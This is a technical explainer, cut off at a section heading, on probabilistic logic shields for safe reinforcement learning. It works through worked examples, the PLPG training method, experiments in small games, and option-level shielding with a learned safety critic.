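The policy part is an annotated disjunction. Its probabilities come from the base policy, the network that would choose moves without the shield. The sensor facts describe only what is relevant to safety, so they include the lava but not the position of the goal. Under the rules, a move is unsafe if there is lava in that direction.

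Only the numbers in the policy and sensor parts change between steps of the game, so the same compiled circuit works for every state.

The shield needs three results, and all of them come from this one program. Querying `safe` gives the policy safety, the probability that a move drawn from the base policy turns out to be safe:

$$P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)=\sum_a P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

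Querying `safe` with a particular move as evidence gives that move's action safety, P(safe|s,a), as in the car example. Querying a move with `safe` as the evidence gives the shielded policy. By the formula for evidence, this is the probability that the agent makes the move and stays safe, divided by the probability that it stays safe:

$$\pi^+(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)}$$

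Sampling moves by trial and error would produce exactly the same distribution as the shielded policy, but slowly. Each trial draws a move from the base policy and a possible world from the sensor facts. If the move is safe in that world, the procedure keeps it; otherwise, it draws both again. The circuit computes the distribution without sampling.

### The numbers beside the lava

The sensors give a probability of 0.1 for lava on the left and 0.9 for lava on the right, so moving left is safe with probability 0.9 and moving right with probability 0.1. There is certainly no lava above or below the agent.

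| Move | Base policy | Action safety | Product | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| right | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| up | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| down | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

The products sum to 0.36, which is the policy safety before shielding. Dividing each product by 0.36 gives the last column. After shielding, the policy safety is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 + 0.56 × 1, or 0.80, so the chance of stepping into lava falls from 64 to 20 per cent.

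That is a big improvement, but few people would call the result safe. The agent still moves right about one time in five, towards a place with a 0.9 probability of lava, and these moves account for most of the remaining risk.

Part of the explanation is that the shielded policy treats `safe` as evidence, as if someone had already observed that the step was safe. Lava is less common in the worlds where the step is safe, so the program's probability of lava on the right falls from 0.9 to 0.725. The shielded policy gives each action the probability it has in those worlds, but the real agent has to act before anyone knows whether it is in one of them.

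The shielded policy also depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy gave moving right a probability of 0.99 and moving down 0.01, the shielded policy would still move right 91 per cent of the time. The shield can only shift probability among moves that the base policy might already make. In the published example, moving up is perfectly safe, but its probability stays at zero because the base policy never chooses it.

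The car example works the same way. Under its further rules, turning towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.4, so turning left is safe with probability 0.92 and turning right with probability 0.8. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), a short account of the work by Yang and colleagues, gives a policy safety of 0.592. Accelerating has an action safety of 0.28, so the shield multiplies its probability by 0.28/0.592, or 0.47, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.24. The shield raises the policy safety to 0.76.

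### Why the shield never lowers policy safety

Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is at least as safe as its base policy in every state. Write p for the action safety of a move, and E for an average over the moves, weighted by the base policy. The policy safety before shielding is then E[p]. After shielding it is

$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)=\sum_a \pi^+(a\mid s)\,p(a)=\frac{\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p(a)^2}{E[p]}=\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

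Subtracting the old policy safety gives the gain:

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}-E[p]=\frac{E[p^2]-E[p]^2}{E[p]}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]}$$

A variance is never negative, so the gain is never negative either. Yang and colleagues reach the same result with Jensen's inequality, which gives E[p²] ≥ E[p]². Beside the lava, the variance is 0.1584. Dividing it by 0.36 gives a gain of 0.44, the difference between 0.80 and 0.36.

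The gain therefore depends on how much the moves differ in safety. If they are all equally risky, the variance is zero and the shield does not change the base policy. For example, an agent with a 0.9 probability of lava on every side moves exactly as it would without a shield. Yang and colleagues call the shielded policy "always safer", but "never less safe" would be more accurate.

Only the ratios between the action safeties affect how the shield reweights actions, because a factor common to all of them cancels out of the formula. The shield therefore treats two moves that are safe with probabilities 0.9 and 0.45 the same as two moves that are safe with probabilities 0.02 and 0.01. In the second case both moves are almost certainly unsafe, but the shielded policy doesn't reflect this. A designer could have the program report the policy safety and stop the agent when it gets too low, but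 the shield itself doesn't do this.

If every p is 0 or 1, the formula reproduces the hard shield. Unsafe moves get probability zero, and the probabilities of the other moves grow by the same factor. Since p² equals p when p is 0 or 1, the new policy's safety, E[p²]/E[p], is 1.

The formula is undefined when every move the base policy might make is certain to be unsafe, because it divides by the policy safety, which is then zero. Hard shields have a similar problem. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield cannot be computed if no safe action exists, and that the practical remedy is to relax the safety requirements.

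In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), the shield normally allows an action only if the agent can then keep the risk over a fixed number of steps below a set limit. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows the safest one and any others that are almost as safe. Yang and colleagues' formula has no rule for this case, so whoever implements it has to add one.

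When neural networks serve as sensors, exact zeros are rare, but very small probabilities cause a related problem. If one move is safe with probability 0.001 and another with probability 0.002, the shield doubles the odds of the second relative to the first, even though the difference may be only sensor noise.

### Compared with a cut-off

Beside the lava, a hard shield that rounds the probabilities is safer than a probabilistic shield that uses their exact values. With a cut-off of 0.5, the hard shield treats the lava on the right as certain and ignores the possible lava on the left. It blocks the move to the right, and the agent then moves left with probability 1/3 and down with probability 2/3. According to the original sensor readings, this policy is safe with probability 0.97, compared with 0.80 for the probabilistic shield.

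If the reading on the right is 0.4 instead of 0.9, the hard shield rounds every lava reading down to zero and leaves the base policy unchanged, with a policy safety of 0.71. The probabilistic shield still raises safety slightly, to 0.75.

So neither kind of shield is safer in every state. A designer who finds a policy safety of 0.80 too low could apply the formula again to the shielded policy. That would reduce the probability of moving right to 0.02 and raise the policy safety to 0.95, but it would also interfere more with what the agent has learned. The stronger arguments for the probabilistic shield are that its response changes gradually with the sensor readings and that an agent can learn through it.

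### What the guarantee covers

The proof concerns safety as the program calculates it. Suppose the sensors have mixed up the two sides, and there is certainly lava on the left and none on the right. The base policy moves left with probability 0.1, and the shielded policy with probability 0.25. Each move left kills the agent. The program calculates that the shield has cut the risk of death from 64 to 20 per cent, but the shield has actually raised it from 10 to 25 per cent.

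Mistakes like this do little harm if they are as rare as the readings imply. When the sensors report 0.9, there should be lava in nine out of ten cases. If the readings meet this standard and the rules are correct, the policy safety is also the fraction of such steps the agent would survive. A sensor can be right almost every time and still fail this standard, for instance if it reports 0.999 when it is wrong.

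The rules can also be wrong or incomplete. The lava program has no rule about monsters, so it gives moving down an action safety of 1 even if a monster is standing there. Könighofer and colleagues stress that no shield can prevent a danger that its model of the world leaves out. Yang and colleagues call for further study of how the safety program relates to the real environment.

Even with a perfect program, the proof sets no limit on risk. It compares two policies in the same state, and the safer one can still be dangerous. Small risks also add up, since an agent that survives each step with probability 0.99 survives 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual form of the shield considers only the next action. A safe step can therefore lead to a place where every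 further step is dangerous.

Setting a separate limit for each action does not solve this. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that standard probabilistic shields, which block individual actions that are too risky, do not bound the total probability of ending in a bad state. Other shields do, such as the one in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings et al., 2026), but they need data on how the environment responds to actions.

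### Four games

Debot and colleagues built four game worlds in which the agent has to reach a staircase. In Cliff, a textbook problem adapted to MiniHack, it has to avoid a strip of lava. In Monster Room, monsters appear at random places and chase it. In Lava Lake, the lava is in random places and the floor is slippery.

In the fourth world, Key Room, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door, and the positions of the key, door, start and staircase change in every episode. The rules steer the agent towards fetching the key before it goes to the door, mainly to save useless walking rather than to avoid danger. This works because the rules can define `safe` in the formula as any property that an action may have, not just freedom from harm, and the shield will make actions with that property more likely.

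To add a new shield, a user writes a ProbLog file containing the rules, and a function that turns the game's observations into sensor values. The agents learn with standard reinforcement learning software. Debot and colleagues say that shielded agents learn faster than agents whose rewards include penalties for unsafe behaviour. They explain that in Cliff, the shield keeps the agent out of the lava and directs its exploration towards the useful parts of the map. According to the project's web page, *NeSy MiniHack*, shielded agents also die far less often during training than unshielded ones. Neither the paper nor the web page gives measurements, so the size of these effects is unknown. The work won an award for the best technical demonstration at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025.

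The agent also has perfect sensors in all four games. MiniHack can give the agent the identity and location of each object, so the agent doesn't need to recognise lava in an image. The published example uses 0.1 and 0.9 to show how the method would handle noisy sensors. In Cliff, the lava stays in place and the floor isn't slippery, so every move is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe, and the probabilistic shield does the same thing as a hard shield.

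In Lava Lake, by contrast, the floor is slippery. Suppose a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1, and the only lava is to the agent's right. Moving right is then safe with probability 0.2, moving up or down with probability 0.9, and moving left with probability 1. Even with perfect sensors, the program still has to compare the risks of different actions.

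### Changing the rules after training

Debot and colleagues say a user can add lava or monsters, or replace the shield, and still guarantee the agent's safety without retraining it. Visitors to the project's website can try this with trained agents, and can also give a shield to an agent that learned without one.

The claim is plausible because the shield reweights actions at the moment the agent chooses one. The proof holds for any base policy, whatever rules the agent learned it under. If the sensors are perfect and the floor isn't slippery, the next step is certain to be safe, as long as the base policy gives some safe move a probability above zero. On a slippery floor, the proof guarantees only that the new shield won't lower the policy's safety, as measured by the shield's own program.

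Neither guarantee ensures that the agent will still complete its task. If new lava blocks the route it has learned, the shield will keep the agent out of the lava, but the base policy may not lead it around, and the agent may wander nearby until the episode ends.

Removing a shield is riskier than adding one. Suppose an agent learns in Cliff with rewards that depend on its shielded moves. A move into the lava has an action safety of zero, so its shielded probability is zero whatever probability the base policy gives it. Training therefore doesn't push the network to make the move less likely. The agent can finish training without ever entering the lava, yet have a base policy that would take it there if the shield were removed.

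## Training through the shield in Stars, Pacman and Car Racing

An agent that trains behind a shield can learn a base policy that would still take unsafe actions without the shield, depending on how training treats the actions it blocks. Yang and colleagues proposed the probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG), a training method that differentiates through the shield, and tested it in three small games in 2023.

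### The policy gradient

The policy network has weights θ, and its goal is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, J(θ). A policy gradient method estimates how J changes with the weights and moves them in the direction that raises it:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=E_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Ψₜ estimates how much reward follows the action taken at step t. If it is positive, the update makes that action more likely in that state, and if it is negative, less likely. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 2000) proved that the gradient needs no term for how changing the policy affects which states the agent visits. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own experience, without a model of the environment.

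*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions. The network gives all four the same score, so the softmax gives each a probability of 0.25. The agent takes the first action and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is +0.75 for the first action's score and −0.25 for each of the others. In general, with a reward of 1, the gradient is 1 − *p* for the score of the action taken and −*p* for the score of every other action, where *p* is that action's probability.

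### When the shield chooses and the base policy learns

The formula assumes that the agent draws its actions from the policy it is updating. With a hard shield, the agent often draws them from the shielded policy π⁺ instead, but the learning software has no access to the shield and updates the base policy π as if the actions had come from π.

In this example, an obstacle is certain to be in front of the car, and the hard shield blocks accelerating. The car brakes, and the result has a value of 1. The last two columns give the gradient for each action's score.

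| Action | Base policy | Shielded policy | Gradient using π | Gradient using π⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| accelerate | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| brake | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| left | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| right | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

If the result is worth −1 instead, all the signs flip, and the update using π raises the score for accelerating by 0.5. A bad result from braking therefore favours driving into the obstacle. In ordinary training such effects average out because the agent also tries accelerating and sees the result, but here the shield always prevents it from accelerating.

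If every permitted action is worth −1, the agent has no reason to change anything, and the updates using π⁺ average to zero. But the updates using π still raise the score for accelerating by 0.5 on average and lower the score for turning right by 0.2 and the other three by 0.1 each. Yang and colleagues call this a policy mismatch and cite earlier work in which it led to poor policies even though the shield had perfect safety information.

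### Differentiating the shielded policy

PLPG puts π⁺ in place of π throughout the formula. Taking the logarithm of the shielded policy turns its product and quotient into a sum:

$$\log\pi^+(a\mid s)=\log P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)+\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)$$

The first term depends on the sensors and the rules. If these stay fixed while the policy network learns, its gradient is zero, which leaves

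$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi^+(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)$$

The second term on the right corrects for the shield. It is an average over all the actions, weighted by the shielded policy:

$$\nabla_\theta\log P_\pi(\text{safe}\mid s)=\sum_b \pi^+(b\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(b\mid s)$$

If the shield permits only one action, π⁺ gives that action probability 1, so the average equals that action's own gradient. The two terms cancel and the update is zero. This is correct because the agent had no choice, so the outcome contains no information about which action to prefer. Updating the base policy instead would reward or punish the network for an action the shield forced.

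The correction is the same whichever action the agent took, so it cancels on average if Ψ is the difference between each result and the exact average result in that state. Many algorithms approximate this by using a second network to estimate the average. The mismatch then does harm mainly through errors in that estimate and by making individual updates noisier or larger than they should be.

An experiment by Huang and Ontañón is consistent with this. Their agents collected resources in a small strategy game where most commands are invalid in any given situation, and a mask blocked many of the invalid ones. On the largest map, agents that updated the masked policy needed 18 per cent of the training time to reach the target score. Agents that chose actions from the masked policy but updated the unmasked one needed 49 per cent, and their policy changed much more from one update to the next.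 The final scores were nearly the same, at 40 and 38.5 respectively.

Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training. On the largest map, the correctly trained agents' score fell from 40 to 17, and they tried to command nonexistent units about 150 times in games of at most 200 steps.

Yang and colleagues write that hard shields can't use the corrected gradient because they are not differentiable. This is true of a shield that runs as a separate program and rejects proposals one at a time. But Huang and Ontañón prove that a yes-or-no mask inside the policy gives a valid policy gradient, because the mask doesn't depend on the network's weights. Current software works this way. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), formal verification produces the shield, and the learning algorithm receives it as a mask at every step. The mismatch comes from how people have connected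 hard shields to learning agents, and fixing it doesn't require probabilities.

### The safety loss

When safety is uncertain, the shielded gradient can teach the agent to repeat a move that will probably kill it. For example, the agent beside the lava moves right with probability 0.19 after shielding. If it moves right, happens to survive and gets a reward of 1, the gradient is +0.81 for the score of moving right, −0.56 for down and −0.25 for left.

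Yang and colleagues therefore add the safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe|s), which is the semantic loss applied to the policy. It is zero for a policy that is certain to be safe. Beside the lava, where the shielded policy is safe with probability 0.80, it is 0.22. Training should maximise the reward plus the logarithm of policy safety, with a weight α ≥ 0 on the second part:

$$E_{\pi^+_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^+_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\log P_{\pi^+_\theta}(\text{safe}\mid s_t)\Big]$$

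The published equation has a minus sign before α because that term is written as the gradient of a loss. Using the equation as published for gradient ascent would train the agent to be less safe. The accompanying text makes clear that the aim is to maximise a combination of reward and policy safety.

For a softmax policy, the safety term changes the score of action i by

$$\frac{\pi^+(i\mid s)\,\big(P(\text{safe}\mid s,i)-P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)\big)}{P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}\mid s)}$$

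so it favours actions that are safer than the current average. Beside the lava it is −0.17 for right, +0.14 for down and +0.03 for left. The agent doesn't have to try any of these moves to get this correction, since the program computes the safety of all of them. A single lucky step to the right still outweighs it when α is 1, but the correction applies on every visit, whichever move the agent makes.

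### The convergence claim

Yang and colleagues state that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in every state. Each action's safety is then either 0 or 1. If a safe action is available, the shielded policy is certain to be safe. The safety loss is therefore zero whatever the weights, which leaves only the shielded policy gradient. This gradient has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, so the theorem of Sutton and colleagues applies.

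That theorem guarantees convergence only to a local optimum, where the gradient is zero. It requires bounded rewards, step sizes that shrink in a certain way, and a value estimate of a matching form. The agents in the 2023 experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Yang and colleagues make no convergence claim for noisy sensors, which are the reason for using probabilities.

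### The three games

Stars uses a 15 by 15 grid. The agent earns 1 point for each star and 10 more for collecting them all, and loses 0.1 points for each move. If it enters a fire, the game is lost. In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, the agent has to complete a lap without driving on the grass. The agents see a small greyscale image and choose among five actions.

Each game has an easier and a harder configuration. In the harder version of Stars, the agent slips to one side or the other with a total probability of 0.1. Pacman has one ghost or two, and Car Racing has a smoother or a curlier track.

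Yang and colleagues compared PLPG with unshielded PPO, a hard shield that uses the same sensors and rules as PLPG, and a hard shield that lets any action through with a small probability ε. They trained every agent for 600,000 steps and ran every experiment with five random seeds. The perfect sensors give the true state of the cells or track around the agent. The noisy sensors are neural networks with an accuracy above 99 per cent, measured on 100 images. The hard shields round the networks' outputs to 0 or 1.

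The table shows violations over the whole of training, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs between games.

| Configuration | No shield | Hard shield, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | Hard shield, noisy sensors | Hard shield with ε, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
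| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that with perfect sensors, PLPG's violations were 50.2 per cent lower than PPO's and 25.7 per cent lower than the hard shield's. With noisy sensors, the figures were 51.3 and 24.5 per cent. These appear to be differences on the 0-to-1 scale rather than relative reductions. With perfect sensors, violations average 0.78 without a shield, 0.58 with the hard shield and 0.34 with PLPG, so PLPG cut violations by roughly 57 per cent relative to PPO and 41 per cent relative to the hard shield.

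The extra safety did not reduce return on average. With perfect sensors, PLPG's average return, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 0.5 points above PPO's and 4.8 above the hard shield's. With noisy sensors, it was 4.5 and 6.5 points above, respectively. A summary on AIhub describes the PLPG agent as the safest and most rewarding of all, which is true of the averages but not of every game. On the smoother racing track with perfect sensors, PLPG's return was 62, against 77 for PPO and 74 for the hard shield.

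The table gives little support for Yang and colleagues' conclusion that rounding sensor readings harms safety. The hard shield's violations average 0.58 with perfect sensors and 0.55 with noisy ones, so rounding did no visible damage, and PLPG's lead is about the same in both cases. With sensors this accurate, there was hardly any noise to handle. PLPG's advantage more likely comes from the way it trains. The baselines did not include a hard shield applied as a mask, which would have tested this directly.

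PPO was also a weak baseline for safety. It had no safety sensors, and driving on the grass carried no penalty, so training did little to discourage it.

### Why the hard shield made the car worse

In Car Racing, the agent with the hard shield and perfect sensors drove onto the grass more often than the agent with no shield. Yang and colleagues report an increase of 18 per cent, again on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 31 per cent in relative terms.

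The safety program has only two rules about grass, one for each side of the car. If there is grass on only one side, the car may neither turn towards it nor accelerate. Everything else counts as safe. But a car that enters a bend too fast will slide onto the grass while braking or doing nothing, and the program gives both actions a safety of 1. It has no predicate for speed or friction. There is a sensor for grass straight ahead, but neither rule uses it, so a car with grass in front and none beside it may accelerate.

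This explains why the shield could not keep the car on the track, but not why it did worse than no shield. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent with inadequate sensors must be able to take slightly unsafe actions to learn, and that PLPG allows this while the hard shield doesn't. That may be true when the sensors are noisy, but it can't be when they are perfect. The rules contain no probabilities, so with perfect sensors the safety of every action is exactly 0 or 1, and the two shields block the same actions.

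The difference must come from training. Without the safety loss, PLPG's violations were 0.58 on the smoother track and 0.32 on the curlier one, compared with 0.84 and 0.67 for the hard shield. Adding the safety loss reduced them to 0.21 and 0.17.

The second improvement is puzzling because the safety loss as published should have no effect when the sensors are perfect. Braking is always permitted, so the shielded policy is completely safe under the program and the loss is zero. The experiments may have penalised the unsafe part of the base policy instead, which would train the network to prefer permitted actions even without the shield. The improvement could also be due to chance, since there were only five seeds.

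### The weight α, and each gradient alone

Yang and colleagues tried five values of α with noisy sensors. Averaged over the six configurations, the results were:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Violations | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

They place the best values of α between 0.1 and 1. On these averages, 0.1 is the natural choice because it removes more than a quarter of the violations and barely lowers return. Pacman is an exception, with the fewest violations at α = 0.

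At α = 5, the agents earned little reward and broke the rules more often. On the more winding track, their violation score was 0.77, worse than that of PPO without a shield. A large α makes the agent pursue safety as the program computes it, which in Car Racing differs a lot from staying off the grass.

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues picked the α with the fewest violations in each configuration, while the plain hard shield had nothing to tune. Picking α this way made little difference with noisy sensors, where using 0.1 everywhere would have given average violations of 0.35 instead of 0.33. Tuning ε helped the hard shield less, since higher values generally raised both the return and the violations.

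They also trained agents with only one of the two gradients. With perfect sensors, using both gave 24.7 per cent fewer violations than the safety gradient alone and 10.8 per cent fewer than the shielded policy gradient alone. With noisy sensors, the figures were 25.5 and 15.5 per cent. The agent with only the safety gradient ran into fires in the easier version of Stars, which a shield with perfect sensors prevents completely, so it seems to have acted without a shield.

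In Car Racing, though, that agent did better than full PLPG on the smoother track with perfect sensors, with fewer violations (0.14 against 0.21) and a much higher return (1.00 against 0.62). A penalty can teach a network to slow down before a bend if that helps it avoid states where the rules are easily broken. A shield that evaluates only the next action, without accounting for speed, cannot prevent the slide.

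### Outside these games

Violations fell with the shield but didn't stop. In Pacman with one ghost, a score of 0.65 means the ghost caught the agent about 4,550 times during training, which is tolerable only in a simulator. Without a shield, the ghost caught it about 6,440 times.

The worlds were also small, and Yang and colleagues reused the same map in every episode, so the results don't show how the agents would behave on a new map or track. They wrote each game's rules by hand. They trained the sensor networks beforehand and froze them, so the experiments never used one of the method's main advantages, the ability to improve perception through the rules.

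ProbLog requires discrete actions, so Yang and colleagues reduced the continuous steering, braking and acceleration of the original Car Racing game to five fixed commands. Safeguards for continuous actions often replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how this can shrink the gradient that reaches the policy. PLPG also needs a differentiable policy, although later work adapted the shield to agents that learn the value of each action instead.

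In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), an outside group, gave PLPG a harder test. They ran it on 16 puzzle tasks, including Sudoku with handwritten digits and placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The agents had no ready-made sensors and had to learn what the symbols meant from being told whether a move had broken a rule. PLPG broke the rules in fewer episodes than PPO in every task, but its share of episodes with violations ranged from 5.9 to 98.2 per cent. It was 10.4 per cent with four queens and 98.2 per cent with ten.

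Han and colleagues' method kept the share between 0.1 and 6.1 per cent. It finds the most probable state of the board and blocks every action that would break a rule in that state. A single violation makes an episode a failure, so a shield that still allows bad moves with a small probability at each step is at a disadvantage in long puzzles. The new method also encodes which boards are possible, for example that a cell can't contain two digits, so its lead isn't due only to the hard mask.

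## Safety over many steps in a simulated city

A shield that evaluates only the next action can let an agent reach a state where every action is dangerous. Ascari and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. The shield rates accelerating as safe because it breaks no rule and causes no immediate collision. If the light then turns red, the car may be too close to stop, and the shield will rate every available action as unsafe.

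To detect the danger in time, the shield has to estimate at the green light what will happen over the next several steps. It can calculate this from a description of how the world changes, or learn it from experience.

### Writing the future into the program

Yang and colleagues tried the calculation in Pacman. Their program adds a time argument to the positions of the agent and the ghosts, and describes two steps. The agent takes its chosen action and then stands still. At each step, a ghost can stay or move to any neighbouring cell. The agent crashes if it shares a cell with a ghost after either step.

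The probabilities of the ghost's moves are unknown, so the program makes the harsh assumption that a ghost is present in every cell it could have reached. Suppose a ghost is in the cell above the agent. Within two steps, it could reach any cell that the agent can reach in one. All five actions then have a safety of zero, which leaves the shielding formula undefined. A real agent would keep running away, but the program models only its first move.

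Looking further ahead also takes more sensors, because ghosts further away begin to matter.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Circuit size (nodes) | 116 | 1,073 | 8,246 | 373,676 |
| Compilation | 0.29 s | 0.70 s | 1.70 s | 15.94 s |
| Evaluation | 0.01 s | 0.08 s | 0.66 s | 27.39 s |
| Return | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | not reported |
| Violations | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | not reported |

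Violations fell by 30 per cent when the shield looked three steps ahead instead of one, and return rose slightly. Most of the gain came from adding the second step. Yang and colleagues also used the two-step program for Pacman in their main experiments, so the violation score of 0.65 there already reflects some look-ahead. A one-step shield scored 0.82, not far below the 0.92 of an agent with no shield.

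Adding the fourth step made the circuit 45 times as large. At 27.39 seconds each, the 600,000 decisions of a training run would take 190 days if evaluated one after another. This is partly due to the software of 2023. KLay can evaluate an even larger circuit in milliseconds, so four steps may now be practical. But a car approaching a traffic light may need to look ahead dozens of steps, and the circuit would still grow with each one.

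The circuit grows so fast partly because it represents the whole stretch of time as one formula. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) divides the sequence into steps instead. In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the current one, so the probability of a sequence is a product with one factor per step. Here, each state consists of logical facts, such as the positions of a player and a monster. Rules, neural networks or both determine how one state leads to the next. A user can impose a safety rule as evidence at every step, which leaves only the sequences in which the player is safe throughout. The program keeps a collection of sampled states, called particles, that represent what may be true now. For each particle, it computes the probabilities of the next states given the rule, then samples again. This calculation is exact for variables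 with finitely many values. The program never builds a formula for the whole sequence, and the computation remains differentiable. However, the results are approximate, and someone still has to write or learn the rules for how the world changes.

### Options

Ascari and colleagues' method, probabilistic option shielding, needs no such rules. It builds on the options framework from reinforcement learning. An option is a course of action that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. It consists of the states in which it can start, a policy for choosing individual actions, and a probability β(s) that it ends when the agent reaches state s. A high-level policy Π(o|s) picks an option o, the agent follows it until it ends, and then the high-level policy picks again.

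The safety of an option is the probability that the agent completes it without a single unsafe step:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=E\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

T is the number of steps the option takes. The factors are the action safeties that the logic program already computes, and E averages over the ways the option could unfold. If an option takes three steps, each safe with probability 0.9, its safety is 0.9³ = 0.729. If it instead took three steps half the time and one step the other half, its safety would be (0.729 + 0.9)/2, or about 0.81.

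Multiplying the steps' safety ratings is correct only if the dangers at different steps are independent once the route is fixed. Ascari and colleagues assume this independence. Suppose each of three steps is rated 0.9 because the brakes have a 0.1 probability of being faulty. The brakes either work for all three steps or for none, so the true safety is 0.9. The formula gives about 0.73, which makes the option look more dangerous than it is.

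The shield then reweights options with the formula that the one-step shield applies to actions. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose either of two streets. One is certainly safe, and the other takes 20 steps that are each safe with probability 0.9. A one-step shield would enter the dangerous street with probability 0.47. The safety of the whole street is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, so the option shield enters it with probability 0.11. The proof that shielding never lowers policy safety also applies to options if their safeties are exact.

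### Learning how safe an option is

Computing the average in the definition directly would require the probabilities with which the environment moves from state to state. Ascari and colleagues avoid this by rewriting the definition so that each state refers to the next one:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=E\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)\Big]$$

The agent takes action a and arrives in state s′. If the option ends there, its safety is the safety of that action. If the option continues, its safety is the safety of that action multiplied by the safety of the rest of the option.

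One can solve this equation by starting with any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. In the three-step example, a guess of 0.5 everywhere gives the following successive estimates.

| Applications | First cell | Second cell | Last cell before the intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Correct values spread backwards from the end of the option, and after three applications the initial guess no longer affects the result. Ascari and colleagues prove more generally that if an option always ends within N steps, the equation has exactly one solution, and N applications reach it from any starting guess between 0 and 1. Their proof compares two guesses and shows that after k applications the results differ by at most the original difference times the largest probability, over all starting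 states, that the option is still running after k steps. That probability is zero after N steps.

Without a maximum length for options or whole episodes, the equation may not determine an option's safety. For example, if an option consists of waiting at a kerb forever and every step is perfectly safe, the equation reduces to the option's safety being equal to itself, which is true of 0.2 as well as of 1.

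An agent without a model of the environment can't apply the right-hand side exactly, but it can sample it. After each real step it computes a target from the safety of the action it took and its current estimate for the state it reached:

$$y=P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta(s')+(1-\beta(s'))\,\hat P(\text{safe}\mid s',o)\big)$$

It then moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way towards y. If the estimate for the first cell is 0.5 and the estimate for the second is 0.81, the target y is 0.729, and a step size of 0.1 raises the first estimate to 0.523. This method applies temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate future rewards, to safety. The learned estimate P̂ is called the safety critic, and it can be a table or a small neural network.

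The one-step program supplies all the logic, so the critic does not need the large circuits of the Pacman test. The critic can also learn from data collected under any high-level policy, because an option's safety does not depend on how often the agent chooses it. Ascari and colleagues therefore tested two versions, one that learns the critic in advance and one that learns it online, while the agent learns its task.

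### The program for the city

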